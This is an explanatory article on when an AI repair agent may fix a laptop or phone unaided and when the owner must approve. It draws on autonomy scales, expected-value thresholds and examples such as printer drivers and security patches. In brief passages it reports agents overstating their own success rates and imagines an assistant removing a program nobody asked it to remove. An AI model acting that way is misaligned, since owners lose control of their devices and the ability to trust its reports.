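# When an AI system may fix a device by itself and when its owner must approve

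## What does it mean for an AI system to fix a device that someone else owns?

Automated repair is the use of software to find and correct faults in a computer, phone or other device without a person doing the work. Update services have installed manufacturers' corrections for decades, and operating systems such as Windows include tools that repair common faults by following a fixed script. AI systems can also repair faults that fixed scripts don't cover, by reading a machine's error records, working out a probable cause and running commands to correct it. The machine usually belongs to someone other than the company that built the AI system, so designers have to decide which repairs the system may carry out by itself and which need a person's approval first.

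A fix is any change made to a device to repair a fault, close a security hole or restore performance. A change made for one of these purposes is still a fix if it makes the device worse. Reading an error log is not a fix, because it doesn't change the device.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing settings, as well as giving answers. Where a chatbot would explain how to reinstall a printer's software, an agent reinstalls it. Beyond that, definitions vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that there is no consensus definition, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent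 more broadly, as a software system that contains one or more AI models and operates and acts in an environment. An AI system that repairs laptops fits both descriptions.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space (the tools it can use and its permissions on them) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). Feng and colleagues add that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a highly capable agent to consult someone before every action, or let a less capable one run unattended on a narrow task. A laptop assistant's capability therefore doesn't determine whether it asks before deleting files.

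Sign-off is a person's explicit approval of a particular fix before the agent applies it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent must pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a human decision-maker, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. By that standard, neither silence nor having accepted the licence terms two years earlier counts as sign-off.

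Standing approval is permission that a person gives once, in advance, for a defined class of fixes, such as installing security patches overnight. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which the user lists in advance the actions that need approval. A fix that the owner didn't foresee is on neither list, so the agent must wait for approval under the first arrangement but can go ahead under the second.

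An approval threshold is the rule that separates fixes an agent applies automatically from fixes that need sign-off. In IMDA's example, the agent pays small bills itself and asks above a preset amount. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run and troubleshoot computing jobs, with a threshold based on location. In the middle setting, the agent edits files in the user's own project and data folders without asking, but asks before it writes anywhere else, partly because an unapproved change to a configuration file could alter the agent's own permissions. It also asks before it submits any job. A stricter setting only proposes changes, and a looser one never asks. Laptop repairs have no ready-made unit like a sum of money or a folder, which is a large part of the difficulty in setting a threshold for them.

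### Who has a say

Four parties may have a claim to decide whether an AI system should fix a device. The owner is the person or organisation that the device belongs to. The user is whoever is using it at the time. The administrator is the person or team with authority to manage it, usually for an employer. On a home computer, this is whoever has the administrator password. The vendor is the company that makes the device or its software and supplies updates.

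Suppose a mother buys a laptop for the household. She owns it, her husband set it up and holds the password, and their teenage son uses it most. The vendors include the makers of the operating system and the printer. A game add-on that the son installed is slowing the laptop down and looks suspicious. The family members and the operating system's maker want different things, all of them reasonable. The son wants to keep the add-on, and the mother wants it removed. The father wants to back up everyone's schoolwork before anyone changes anything, and the operating system's maker wants the laptop updated to the current version by the end of the month.

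The roles are divided differently on an employer's phone. The company owns the phone, a salesperson carries it, the IT department administers it, and the manufacturer releases an update that closes a security hole. The company's directors want the update installed today. The IT department wants a week to check that it does not break the ordering app, and the salesperson wants no restart before a client meeting. The owner and the administrator disagree even though the administrator works for the owner. If the salesperson also keeps family photographs on the phone, the company does not own everything on it.

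Technical writing on agents tends to treat these parties as a single "user", which can be misleading. Feng and colleagues define the user as the entity that issues the initial request. By that definition, the son becomes the user when he types "make this faster", and an agent that then asks the user for approval will get it from him, even though he doesn't own the laptop. The user could also be another AI system. If a vendor's support chatbot called on a repair agent, "the user approved" would mean that the chatbot approved. Valid approval must come from a person with authority over whatever the fix puts at risk.

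### Degrees of automation

Engineers worked on the division of labour between person and machine long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, and the levels were a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without them. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, describes the levels as also a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

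Later writers usually condense the scale to a list. The table below applies it to a faulty printer driver, the software a computer uses to control its printer.

| Level | What the computer does | With a faulty printer driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The owner finds the fault and repairs it by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows every available driver version and every other remedy |
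| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the two likeliest remedies |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends going back to last month's version |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It restores that version after the owner clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It counts down ten minutes, then restores the version |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It restores the version and displays a notice |
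| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It restores the version and keeps an entry in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | It displays a notice only if its own rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | It restores the version and takes no account of the owner |

At level 5, the system makes a fix only if the person approves it. At level 6, the system makes the fix unless the person vetoes it before a countdown ends. Silence counts as consent, even if the owner is out at lunch and never sees the request. From level 7 upwards, people learn of the fix only afterwards, if at all.

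The table has no row for standing approval. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", whereas a standing approval is one decision about many future steps. An owner who gives one in effect moves a whole class of fixes from level 5 to level 7 or beyond. The scale also assumes that only one human is involved. On the family laptop, a level 7 notice may well appear while the son is playing a game, and he will close it before the owner sees it.

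Johnson and colleagues object, more basically, that the levels do not form a true ranking. The original table ran to three pages and set the human's functions beside the computer's, separating the work of finding options from selecting, approving and starting an action. The condensed list drops most of that. It places a computer that narrows the options below one that picks, but the first may have more power if the person has no other way to know what the options were. An owner who sees only "reset the laptop" and "do nothing" has made the choice only in a limited sense. Sheridan remarked that people took the levels more seriously than expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the levels were never meant as design guidance in the original paper.

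Designers still took guidance from them. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, reproduces the ten levels and advises that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. This is level 4, one level below sign-off, so the person has to carry out the action as well as decide on it. The advice makes sense for trained staff, but it works badly in a household where nobody knows how to replace a driver by hand, because a suggestion alone leaves the printer broken.

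Later versions of the scale are in use today. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose and traces them back to the 1978 levels. Each is named for the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably identify consequential actions, which is most of the difficulty with repairs.

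*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, finds three common arrangements. In the first, which is level 5, the agent asks before every potentially consequential action. In the second, it acts and then shows a person the result before committing or continuing. In the third, which uses an approval threshold, it runs freely until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence in its own answer, then stops and asks.

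### Diagnosing freely, asking before acting

The different parts of a repair need not all be automated to the same level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For the printer, the assistant reads the print queue and the error log, diagnoses the fault by noticing that the failures began the day a new driver arrived, decides to restore the previous version, and installs it. A designer can automate the first two stages completely, hold the third at "suggest one" and require sign-off for the fourth.

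*PegasusAI Studio* describes a working system with a similar design. Its agents inspect events, read logs and search documentation without approval, which keeps diagnosis fast. In the middle setting, an agent must ask for approval before it submits a job or changes anything outside the user's project and data folders. IMDA likewise distinguishes an agent that can only read from a system from one that can also write to it.

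Two cautions apply to this division. First, reading changes nothing on the device, but it can expose private information. A thorough diagnosis may take in browsing history or the names of private files, and an assistant that does its analysis on a company's servers sends some of that information off the device. Second, as Johnson and colleagues point out, person and machine depend on each other within a single task. People who approve an action rely on the computer for the proposal, the reasoning behind it and some indication of confidence in it. The mother who approves a return to the previous driver has probably not read the error log. She is approving only the fourth stage, so the value of her approval depends on how well the assistant did the first three.

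### Six fixes on one laptop

Suppose the same family laptop has an AI maintenance assistant that is allowed to read its logs and settings and is technically able to change them. One Sunday evening, the assistant finds six things it could do.

1. It could clear temporary files, the working copies that programs leave behind, because the disk is nearly full. May it delete files that nobody asked it to keep, when someone may have been editing an email attachment in a temporary folder?
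2. It could install a security patch from the operating system's vendor. The patch closes a hole that attackers can use, and it needs a restart. Who picks the moment, if the son has an unsaved essay open?
3. It could roll back the faulty printer driver. Printing would work again, but the older version may lack other corrections that came with the new one. Is a working printer reason enough to undo what the vendor shipped?
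4. It could change the network settings, for example by choosing a different server to look up website addresses, because pages load slowly. The father may have picked the present server to block adult sites. How would the assistant know, and what happens if the change cuts off the connection that it needs to reverse its mistake?
5. It could remove a program that it judges malicious. This is the son's game add-on, which he installed on purpose. Does the assistant's judgement outweigh his, and does the answer change if the program is copying passwords while the family discusses it?
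6. It could reset the machine, which would return the software to its original state and erase the files stored on it. The mother owns the laptop. Can she alone agree to that, when some of the files are her husband's and her son's?

A single autonomy level for the whole assistant would serve the family badly. At level 5, it would interrupt someone over temporary files, and at level 7, the family would read about the reset after their files were gone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* points out that developers can adjust autonomy for each task and each tool. The assistant can therefore follow a different rule for each of the six fixes, and a rule that requires sign-off can also specify who must give it.

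## When is asking the owner worth what it costs?

Asking the owner for approval takes up their attention and delays the fix, but the owner may stop a fix that would have done harm. A designer can weigh these effects by comparing the expected value of each option. This means multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total.

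### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to software assistants. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft Research, LookOut, scanned each email the user opened and could bring up the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

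The analysis begins with four outcomes, because the assistant either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. As the probability that the user wants the action goes up, the expected utility of acting rises in a straight line and the expected utility of doing nothing falls in another. The lines cross at a threshold probability, and the assistant should act only when the probability is above it.

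In a repair, the main uncertainty is whether the fix is right. Let p be the probability that it is, B its benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't, after any undoing. Leaving the device alone counts as zero. Acting is then worth

pB − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(L + B). If a fix could do 25 times as much harm as good, its chance of being right must exceed 25/26, or about 96%. A "right" fix has to mean one that the owner would endorse after seeing the result. Removing the son's game add-on could make the family laptop faster and still be wrong.

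Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. Asking about an unwanted action usually does less harm than carrying it out, but asking about a wanted one is usually worse than doing it, because the question interrupts the user. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

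The thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted action annoys someone more when they are concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help, so the assistant can act on weaker evidence. LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

### An approver who makes mistakes

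LookOut's users generally knew whether they wanted to see their calendars. An owner who has to judge a driver rollback is less reliable, so the approver's errors need terms of their own. Suppose the approver stops a share d of bad fixes and refuses a share r of good ones, and that each request costs c in attention and delay. A refusal leaves the device as it was. Asking is then worth

p(1 − r)B − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

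The first term is the benefit of the good fixes that the approver lets through, and the second is the harm from the bad ones. Subtracting the value of acting leaves (1 − p)dL − prB − c, so asking beats acting when

(1 − p)dL > c + prB

The left side is the harm the approver prevents, and the right side is the burden of the request plus the benefit lost when the approver refuses a good fix. Asking must also be better than doing nothing, so its value must be above zero.

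For someone who approves everything, d and r are both zero, and asking is worse than acting by exactly c. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a general framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, similarly concludes that the answer to a question of any kind isn't worth having if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Authorisation is an important exception for repairs, because an agent may have no right to proceed without a "yes", even if the "yes" reveals nothing about the fix.

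An approver who refuses at random also adds nothing, because d then equals r. Asking can be the best option for some value of p only if d exceeds r by more than c(L + B)/(LB).

### One repair in numbers

For example, returning to last month's printer driver saves the family 20 minutes if it is the right fix (B = 20). If it is wrong, someone in the family loses 500 minutes, about a working day, even after undoing what they can (L = 500). The fix is 99% likely to be right. The mother takes one minute to read and answer the request (c = 1), and she refuses 2% of good fixes (r = 0.02).

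Acting without asking is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500, or 14.8 minutes. If the mother stops 90% of bad fixes, asking is worth 17.9 minutes. If she stops only 13.6%, the rate found in an experiment, asking is worth 14.1 minutes, so the assistant should act without asking. Asking is better only if she stops more than about 28% of bad fixes.

Asking a careless approver wastes 0.7 minutes per fix, while not asking a careful one misses a saving of 3.1 minutes. The value of asking rises linearly with d, so a designer who can't tell which kind of approver the mother is can use the average d. If both kinds are equally likely, that average is about 52%, and the assistant should ask.

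Backing up the system first changes the answer again. If a bad driver then wastes 50 minutes instead of 500, acting is worth 19.3 and asking even the careful approver is worth 18.4. Her judgement is as good as before, but she has less harm to prevent. The backup only helps if it restores what the fix damaged, so an untested one may leave L unchanged.

Delay increases c. Suppose the fix is a security patch with the same numbers as the driver, and attackers are already using the hole it closes. If each hour of waiting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in that takes 500 minutes to clean up, each hour adds half a minute to c. If the assistant asks on Sunday evening and the mother answers twelve hours later, c is 7 minutes instead of 1, and asking is worth 11.9. Asking her makes sense only if she is likely to answer within about six hours. The patch's benefit is probably also higher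 during attacks, so a mistaken refusal would do more harm. A countdown to automatic installation would limit the delay, but the fix might be installed without anyone checking it.

| Case | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver (d = 0.9) | 14.8 | 17.9 | 73.3% and 99.7% |
| Careless approver (d = 0.136) | 14.8 | 14.1 | 95.9% and 98.0% |
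| Careful approver, with a backup (L = 50) | 19.3 | 18.4 | 24.4% and 96.9% |
| Careful approver, twelve-hour wait (c = 7) | 14.8 | 11.9 | 81.9% and 98.4% |

The last column gives the equivalent of Horvitz's two thresholds. With a careless approver, the range in which asking is best shrinks to about two percentage points. The range would disappear if she stopped fewer than about 7% of bad fixes.

### What an interruption costs

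Changing only the penalty for asking a question can change whether an AI system should ask it. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that fails at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one 11, and a question 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these figures, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is 1 unit and falls to 24% if it is 6. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

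Pathak and Krishna also let the robot check its own force sensors, at a penalty of half a unit. When the penalty for asking a question was 6 units or more, checking the sensors was the best choice for four of the six AI models they tested. Similarly, a laptop assistant can often run another test before it interrupts anyone.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on the same person. It assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time spent answering and for each period that a task stays unfinished. It proves that no policy that considers each task's state in isolation is optimal, because answering one question delays the others. In simulations, the paper's method for coordinating questions had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower on average than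 three standard rules for when to ask. On the family laptop, a question about temporary files could delay one about a program that is copying passwords.

A cruder solution is to cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents that were allowed a fixed number of interruptions with agents that asked whenever they expected to learn enough from the answer. When both asked about equally often, the capped agents' reward was 4.5 points higher. This is weak evidence against expected-value reasoning in general, because the other agents considered only how much a question would reduce uncertainty, not how much was at stake.

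The timing of a question also matters. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading longer messages before opening the calendar, up to a limit, and LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait. The mother will probably mind a question about a printer fault less when she is about to print than during a video call.

### Where p comes from

The formula needs an accurate p, and AI agents have been poor at estimating it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had the same models judge whether the solutions would work. Gemini 3 Pro predicted an average success rate of 77% but succeeded on 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1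 overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. Newer models succeed more often, but their stated confidence may still be inaccurate.

A much smaller error would spoil the printer calculation. If the assistant reports 99% and the true figure is 95%, asking the careful approver is worth 15.1 minutes, but acting is worth −6 and asking the careless approver is worth −4. With the careless approver, the family would therefore do better to leave the printer broken.

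Rescaling a model's predictions against its record of results can work far better than the usual approach of using a cautious estimate. Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, whose calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success, was 0.42. Taking the lower of two predictions, one from before the work and one from after it, reduced the error to 0.32. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced it to 0.30, and rescaling reduced it to 0.01. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) builds the record into training by rewarding confidence that matches whether the whole task eventually succeeds.

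Past results therefore seem to be a better source for p than an agent's assessment of its own work. Pathak and Krishna reach the same conclusion about their robot, because the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether a diagnosis was correct. Their models were small and the failures simulated, but the advice applies here too. A vendor can count how often a driver rollback has worked on similar laptops, but a household has to get that figure from the vendor.

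Even with a good estimate of p, a model may not properly weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The accuracy at which a model stopped escalating to a person and acted on its own prediction ranged from about 54% to over 91%, and larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. When one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, its share of right choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%, and after training on worked examples of the calculation it was almost always right. If the designer already has the numbers, a few lines of ordinary code can do the same calculation without any training.

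### What the averages leave out

L is an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst losses are. Suppose 99 out of 100 bad fixes waste 101 minutes each, and the hundredth destroys the only copy of a family's photographs, a loss equivalent to 40,000 minutes. The average is still 500, so every result above stays the same. A vendor that applies the fix to a million laptops should expect about 100 such disasters, if the failures are independent, and can plan for them, but a family that loses its photographs gets nothing from the minutes saved in other homes.

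Testing is a poor way to rule out rare failures. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, shows that the upper bound on an error rate stays above zero even when a test finds no errors. By a standard approximation, if 300 driver rollbacks all succeed, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

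Many designers respond by setting hard limits that apply whatever the expected value. Lonkar sets pass marks for critical errors that good results elsewhere can't offset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book that models how much autonomy to give an agent, balances the cost of review against the harm from unreviewed actions, but rules out unreviewed action where the law requires review. For repairs, a rule that every reset needs sign-off still relies on the approver, and a careless approver will let most bad resets through. Forbidding the assistant to reset a laptop without a verified backup protects the photographs even if nobody is paying attention.

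The losses may also fall on people who had no say. If the mother approves the reset, she spends a minute, but her son may lose his essay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats harm to people outside the arrangement as an externality, the economists' term for a loss that a decision imposes on others, and sums it over everyone the action affects. Including the son's loss in L is a clear improvement, but the total can still favour a fix that helps three people slightly and hurts one badly. The mother is also less likely to catch the mistake, because she doesn't know what is in his folders. Requiring the son's agreement too would address both problems, but it would raise c.

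Who chooses the numbers also matters. A vendor that bases L on its own support costs will set it too low, because those costs don't include what the owner loses, such as photographs.

Finally, an owner may value being asked for its own sake. A designer can represent this by adding a weight for control, v, to the left side of the condition:

(1 − p)dL + v > c + prB

In the printer example, asking is the better choice even with a careless approver if the mother values keeping the decision at about 43 seconds per fix (v = 0.72), which doesn't seem odd. A designer who picks v freely can justify any number of prompts, so the owner should set it, as LookOut's users could set their own utilities. Some owners will reject this calculation and say that the decision is theirs by right. For them, sign-off works as a hard limit and v isn't needed.

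There is also a practical argument for letting people overrule a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows, in a simple model, that a machine uncertain about what a person wants can serve that person better if it lets them switch it off, provided the person is reasonably rational.

### Simpler rules

Few designers have values for all these terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that nobody has estimated the parameters of its model. Most recent papers on agents propose simpler rules, many of which don't account for the approver's mistakes.

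DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold of 1 − c/L, below which the agent should hand the decision to a person. The full condition reduces to this threshold when the person never errs. For the printer driver the threshold is 99.8%, so the assistant would ask the mother however careless she was. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which estimates the cost of overseeing an agent, also leaves out the person's errors, because it penalises errors only in decisions that the agent takes alone.

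*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does include the helper's reliability. In its model, a junior AI agent can pass a task to a senior one. Near the end of the task, it should do so if the senior agent's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of escalating divided by L. This rule suits a helper who takes over the work. The mother couldn't repair the driver herself, so an AI following the rule would never ask her, even though she might know a good reason to refuse the fix.

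Lonkar uses the error that remains after review, which is closer to what an approver does. Review is worthwhile if p, the machine's chance of being right, is below 1 minus the remaining error minus c/L. If the remaining error includes only the bad fixes that the approver lets through, the threshold for the printer driver is 99.7% with the careful approver and 98.9% with the careless one. At p = 99%, the assistant should therefore ask the careful approver but not the careless one, which matches the full calculation.

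Other rules are lists of triggers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the agent escalate if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it would exceed a spending limit. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has three triggers: a rule forbids the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent can't tell whether the action is allowed. None of the three concerns whether the fix will work, so the agent could make a reversible, permitted repair based on a bad diagnosis. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) blocks anything on a list of dangerous actions, allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Such lists are easy to explain and check, and they don't require an estimate of d, but they don't account for how careful the approver is.

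*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) stays closer to expected value. For each available action, including asking, its controller predicts the chance of success, the burden of interaction and the risk of a critical error, then picks the action with the best combination of the three. It learns to make these predictions by trying the alternatives from a saved copy of the environment. A vendor could do that on test machines, but it is hard to reproduce every family's mix of programs and files.

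Horvitz observes that a threshold set by hand implies a set of utilities, even if nobody has written them down, so even a simple rule assumes how bad a mistake is compared with a question. For example, a rule that an assistant must ask whenever it is less than 95% confident makes sense, even with a perfect approver, only if a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question. For the printer driver the ratio is 500, and for a reset that erases the family's files it could be many times higher.

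## Which features of a fix decide whether it needs sign-off?

Designers who can't estimate the benefit and harm of every fix can still sort fixes by eight features they can check beforehand. Seven describe what the fix does: reversibility, blast radius, security urgency, change of function, exposure of private data, cost to the owner, and fit with what the owner asked for. The eighth is where the fix comes from. Several of these features stand in for terms in the expected-value formula. For example, a mistake does more harm when the fix is hard to undo, and waiting for an answer does more harm when the fix is urgent.

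### Reversibility

A fix is reversible if someone can easily return the device and its data to their earlier state. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, studied the consequences of actions that an AI agent might take on a phone. After 12 experts persuaded them that their original three grades of reversibility were too few, they settled on five: an action can be undone in one step, in several steps, only within a time limit, with more difficulty as a process moves on, or only with outside help. A separate category covers effects that remain after the action is undone, such as a confirmation email.

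Even with these definitions, two trained annotators agreed on an action's reversibility only 55.5% of the time, but agreed on its overall impact 95% of the time. A vendor that bases its threshold on reversibility should therefore test the undo on real devices instead of relying on someone's label.

Google's May 2026 update for the Pixel 10 is a hard case. It raises the anti-rollback version of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The phone can't run older Android 16 builds afterwards, according to the warning reproduced by 9to5Google. Android Authority says the protection is meant to keep phones from running vulnerable software. If an attacker could reinstall the old bootloader, the phone would be vulnerable again, so preventing the downgrade is part of the fix.

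Whether a fix can be reversed should count for more when the owner is likely to want the earlier state back. A rule that every irreversible fix needs sign-off would require every Pixel 10 owner to approve this update, though most of them probably don't want to go back to older software. The update removes that option but deletes no photographs or messages, and Droid Life (2026) expected it to reach most phones over the air without trouble.

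### Blast radius

Blast radius is how much a fix can damage if it is wrong, counted in data, functions, devices or people. It depends little on the size of the change. If the AI assistant on the family laptop switches the server that the laptop uses to look up website addresses, it changes one setting and affects only that laptop. The same change on the home router affects every phone and television in the house.

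*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends using nested barriers to limit in advance how much damage an agent can do. The agent runs in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, and with caps on its requests and spending. Tighter barriers make the agent less able to do its job, which is a particular problem for repairs because the agent has to change drivers and system settings.

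In the paper's telecom example, an agent repairs low-severity network faults by itself and passes severe ones to a person. However, the severity of a fault is a poor guide to how much of the system its fix could affect. A slow printer is a minor fault, but an assistant could try to fix it by resetting the laptop.

### Security urgency

Security urgency is how fast the expected harm grows while a security problem goes unfixed. Unlike most of the other features, it is a reason to act without asking the owner.

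The son's game add-on is a hard case because it may or may not be copying passwords. The assistant can immediately block the add-on's internet access, since that is easy to undo, and then ask whether to remove it. When a problem is urgent, the assistant is justified in taking the smallest step that stops the harm. This approach fails when the only adequate step can't be undone, as with the Pixel update.

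*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, recommends suspending an action when the context is too unclear for a decision. Its example is an agent that starts replacing access credentials outside the usual maintenance window. Suspending that action is safe only if the replacement can wait. If someone has stolen the old credentials, the delay gives the thief more time to use them.

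*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends a separate route for emergencies, with stronger identity checks, extra logging and a review afterwards. In a household, the simplest equivalent is a standing approval for urgent patches.

### Change of function

A fix changes function if it adds, removes or alters something the device does, apart from the fault. Microsoft uses a similar test for automated repairs in Windows 11. It asks permission for "recommended" repairs because they may change a setting the user has personalised. It makes "critical" repairs without asking, and describes them as changes the user won't notice.

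Some patches close a security hole but also remove a feature. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported that new firmware for the OnePlus 13 and 15 blocked downgrades, older custom ROMs (versions of Android from other developers) and most methods of reviving a phone that won't start. OnePlus replied that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next regular update (Android Authority, *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026).

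Most OnePlus owners probably lost nothing they used, but a hobbyist who bought the phone to run other software lost a main reason for owning it. The best solution is to ship the security fix separately, and some laws already distinguish security updates from feature updates. If the two can't be separated, the vendor could ask for approval only from the owners likely to care, such as those who have unlocked the bootloader.

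### Exposure of private data

A fix exposes private data if diagnosing or repairing the fault lets a person or program see information they couldn't see before. Exposure is effectively irreversible, because nobody can make a recipient forget what they've read.

A repair may be harmless to the owner's files and still disclose something about the machine, so disclosure should be considered separately. For example, Windows Latest (2025) reports that quick machine recovery, a Windows feature that repairs PCs that can't start, sends the PC's diagnostic data to Microsoft's servers, which analyse the problem and try to send back a fix. An owner whose laptop won't start will find it hard to consider a privacy request carefully, so it is better to ask when the laptop is new.

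In the UT Austin slides, an agent may read files and logs automatically, with access limited to what the task needs. That is reasonable for logs that stay on the laptop, but sending them elsewhere should require separate approval.

### Cost to the owner

Cost is what the owner gives up even if the fix works, such as money, time or mobile data. It differs from blast radius, which measures the damage from a fix that goes wrong.

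A restart is a hard case because the harm it does depends on when it happens. Quick machine recovery restarts the PC automatically, and the owner loses nothing because Windows wasn't running. If the assistant restarts the family laptop after a security patch, the son could lose an unsaved essay. The assistant can install the patch without asking and let whoever is using the laptop choose when to restart. Splitting a fix this way is often better than requiring sign-off for all of it.

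### Fit with the request

A fix fits the request if the owner would agree that they had asked for it. An owner who says "Can you look at this?" is asking for a diagnosis. An assistant that responds by removing a program has gone beyond the request, even if the program caused the trouble.

In an example from *MetaPermit* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, a user asks an agent to check recent transactions and return the amount a friend overpaid for dinner. The system allows a payment of the right amount to the friend's account, but denies one whose details the request doesn't support. The agent needs the payment tool for the task, but that doesn't authorise every use of it. Similarly, a request to fix the printer authorises changes to the printer's driver, but not to the graphics driver.

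A user's request can also permit an action that would otherwise look dangerous. In Errico's example, a system should normally block the deletion of database records but can allow it when the user has asked it to "clean up my test data".

Under the stricter rule in the UT Austin slides, approval covers one exact effect and never a goal, so "fix the printer" would authorise nothing until the owner had seen the precise change. That rule makes sense for publishing students' grades, one of the slides' examples, but it is too strict for a reversible repair at home. Someone who asks for a working printer has surely agreed to going back to last month's driver. A reasonable compromise is to treat a request for repair as sign-off for reversible fixes to the thing it names, and to ask about everything else.

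### Catalogue fixes and composed fixes

A catalogue fix is one that a vendor has already written, tested and published, and that software selects for a particular device. A composed fix is a command or set of changes that an AI agent writes for a particular device. Both may address the same fault, but the approver knows much less about a composed fix.

Microsoft's automated repairs are catalogue fixes. Microsoft's *Troubleshooter for repairing Windows Update system files and settings* describes one that automatically resets the update-checking process on PCs that have stopped checking. Quick machine recovery, which also draws on a catalogue, deals with repeated startup failures from a "known, widespread issue" and automatically applies any repair it finds, according to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* adds that the online search for repairs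 is on by default for home PCs and off by default for PCs that an organisation manages, so that the organisation can choose its own settings.

Suppose the family's printer fails. The vendor's catalogue has a repair that replaces the new driver with the previous one. An AI agent could instead write commands that delete the new driver's files and edit the settings that refer to them, with the same result if all goes well.

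The main difference between a vendor's fix and an agent's is the evidence that it works. The vendor has a record of past results, but the agent's commands may never have run anywhere before, so the only evidence is the agent's own overconfident estimate. The vendor can also test both the repair and the way to undo it. A digital signature on the vendor's file shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the fix is good for the owner, as the OnePlus hobbyists discovered.

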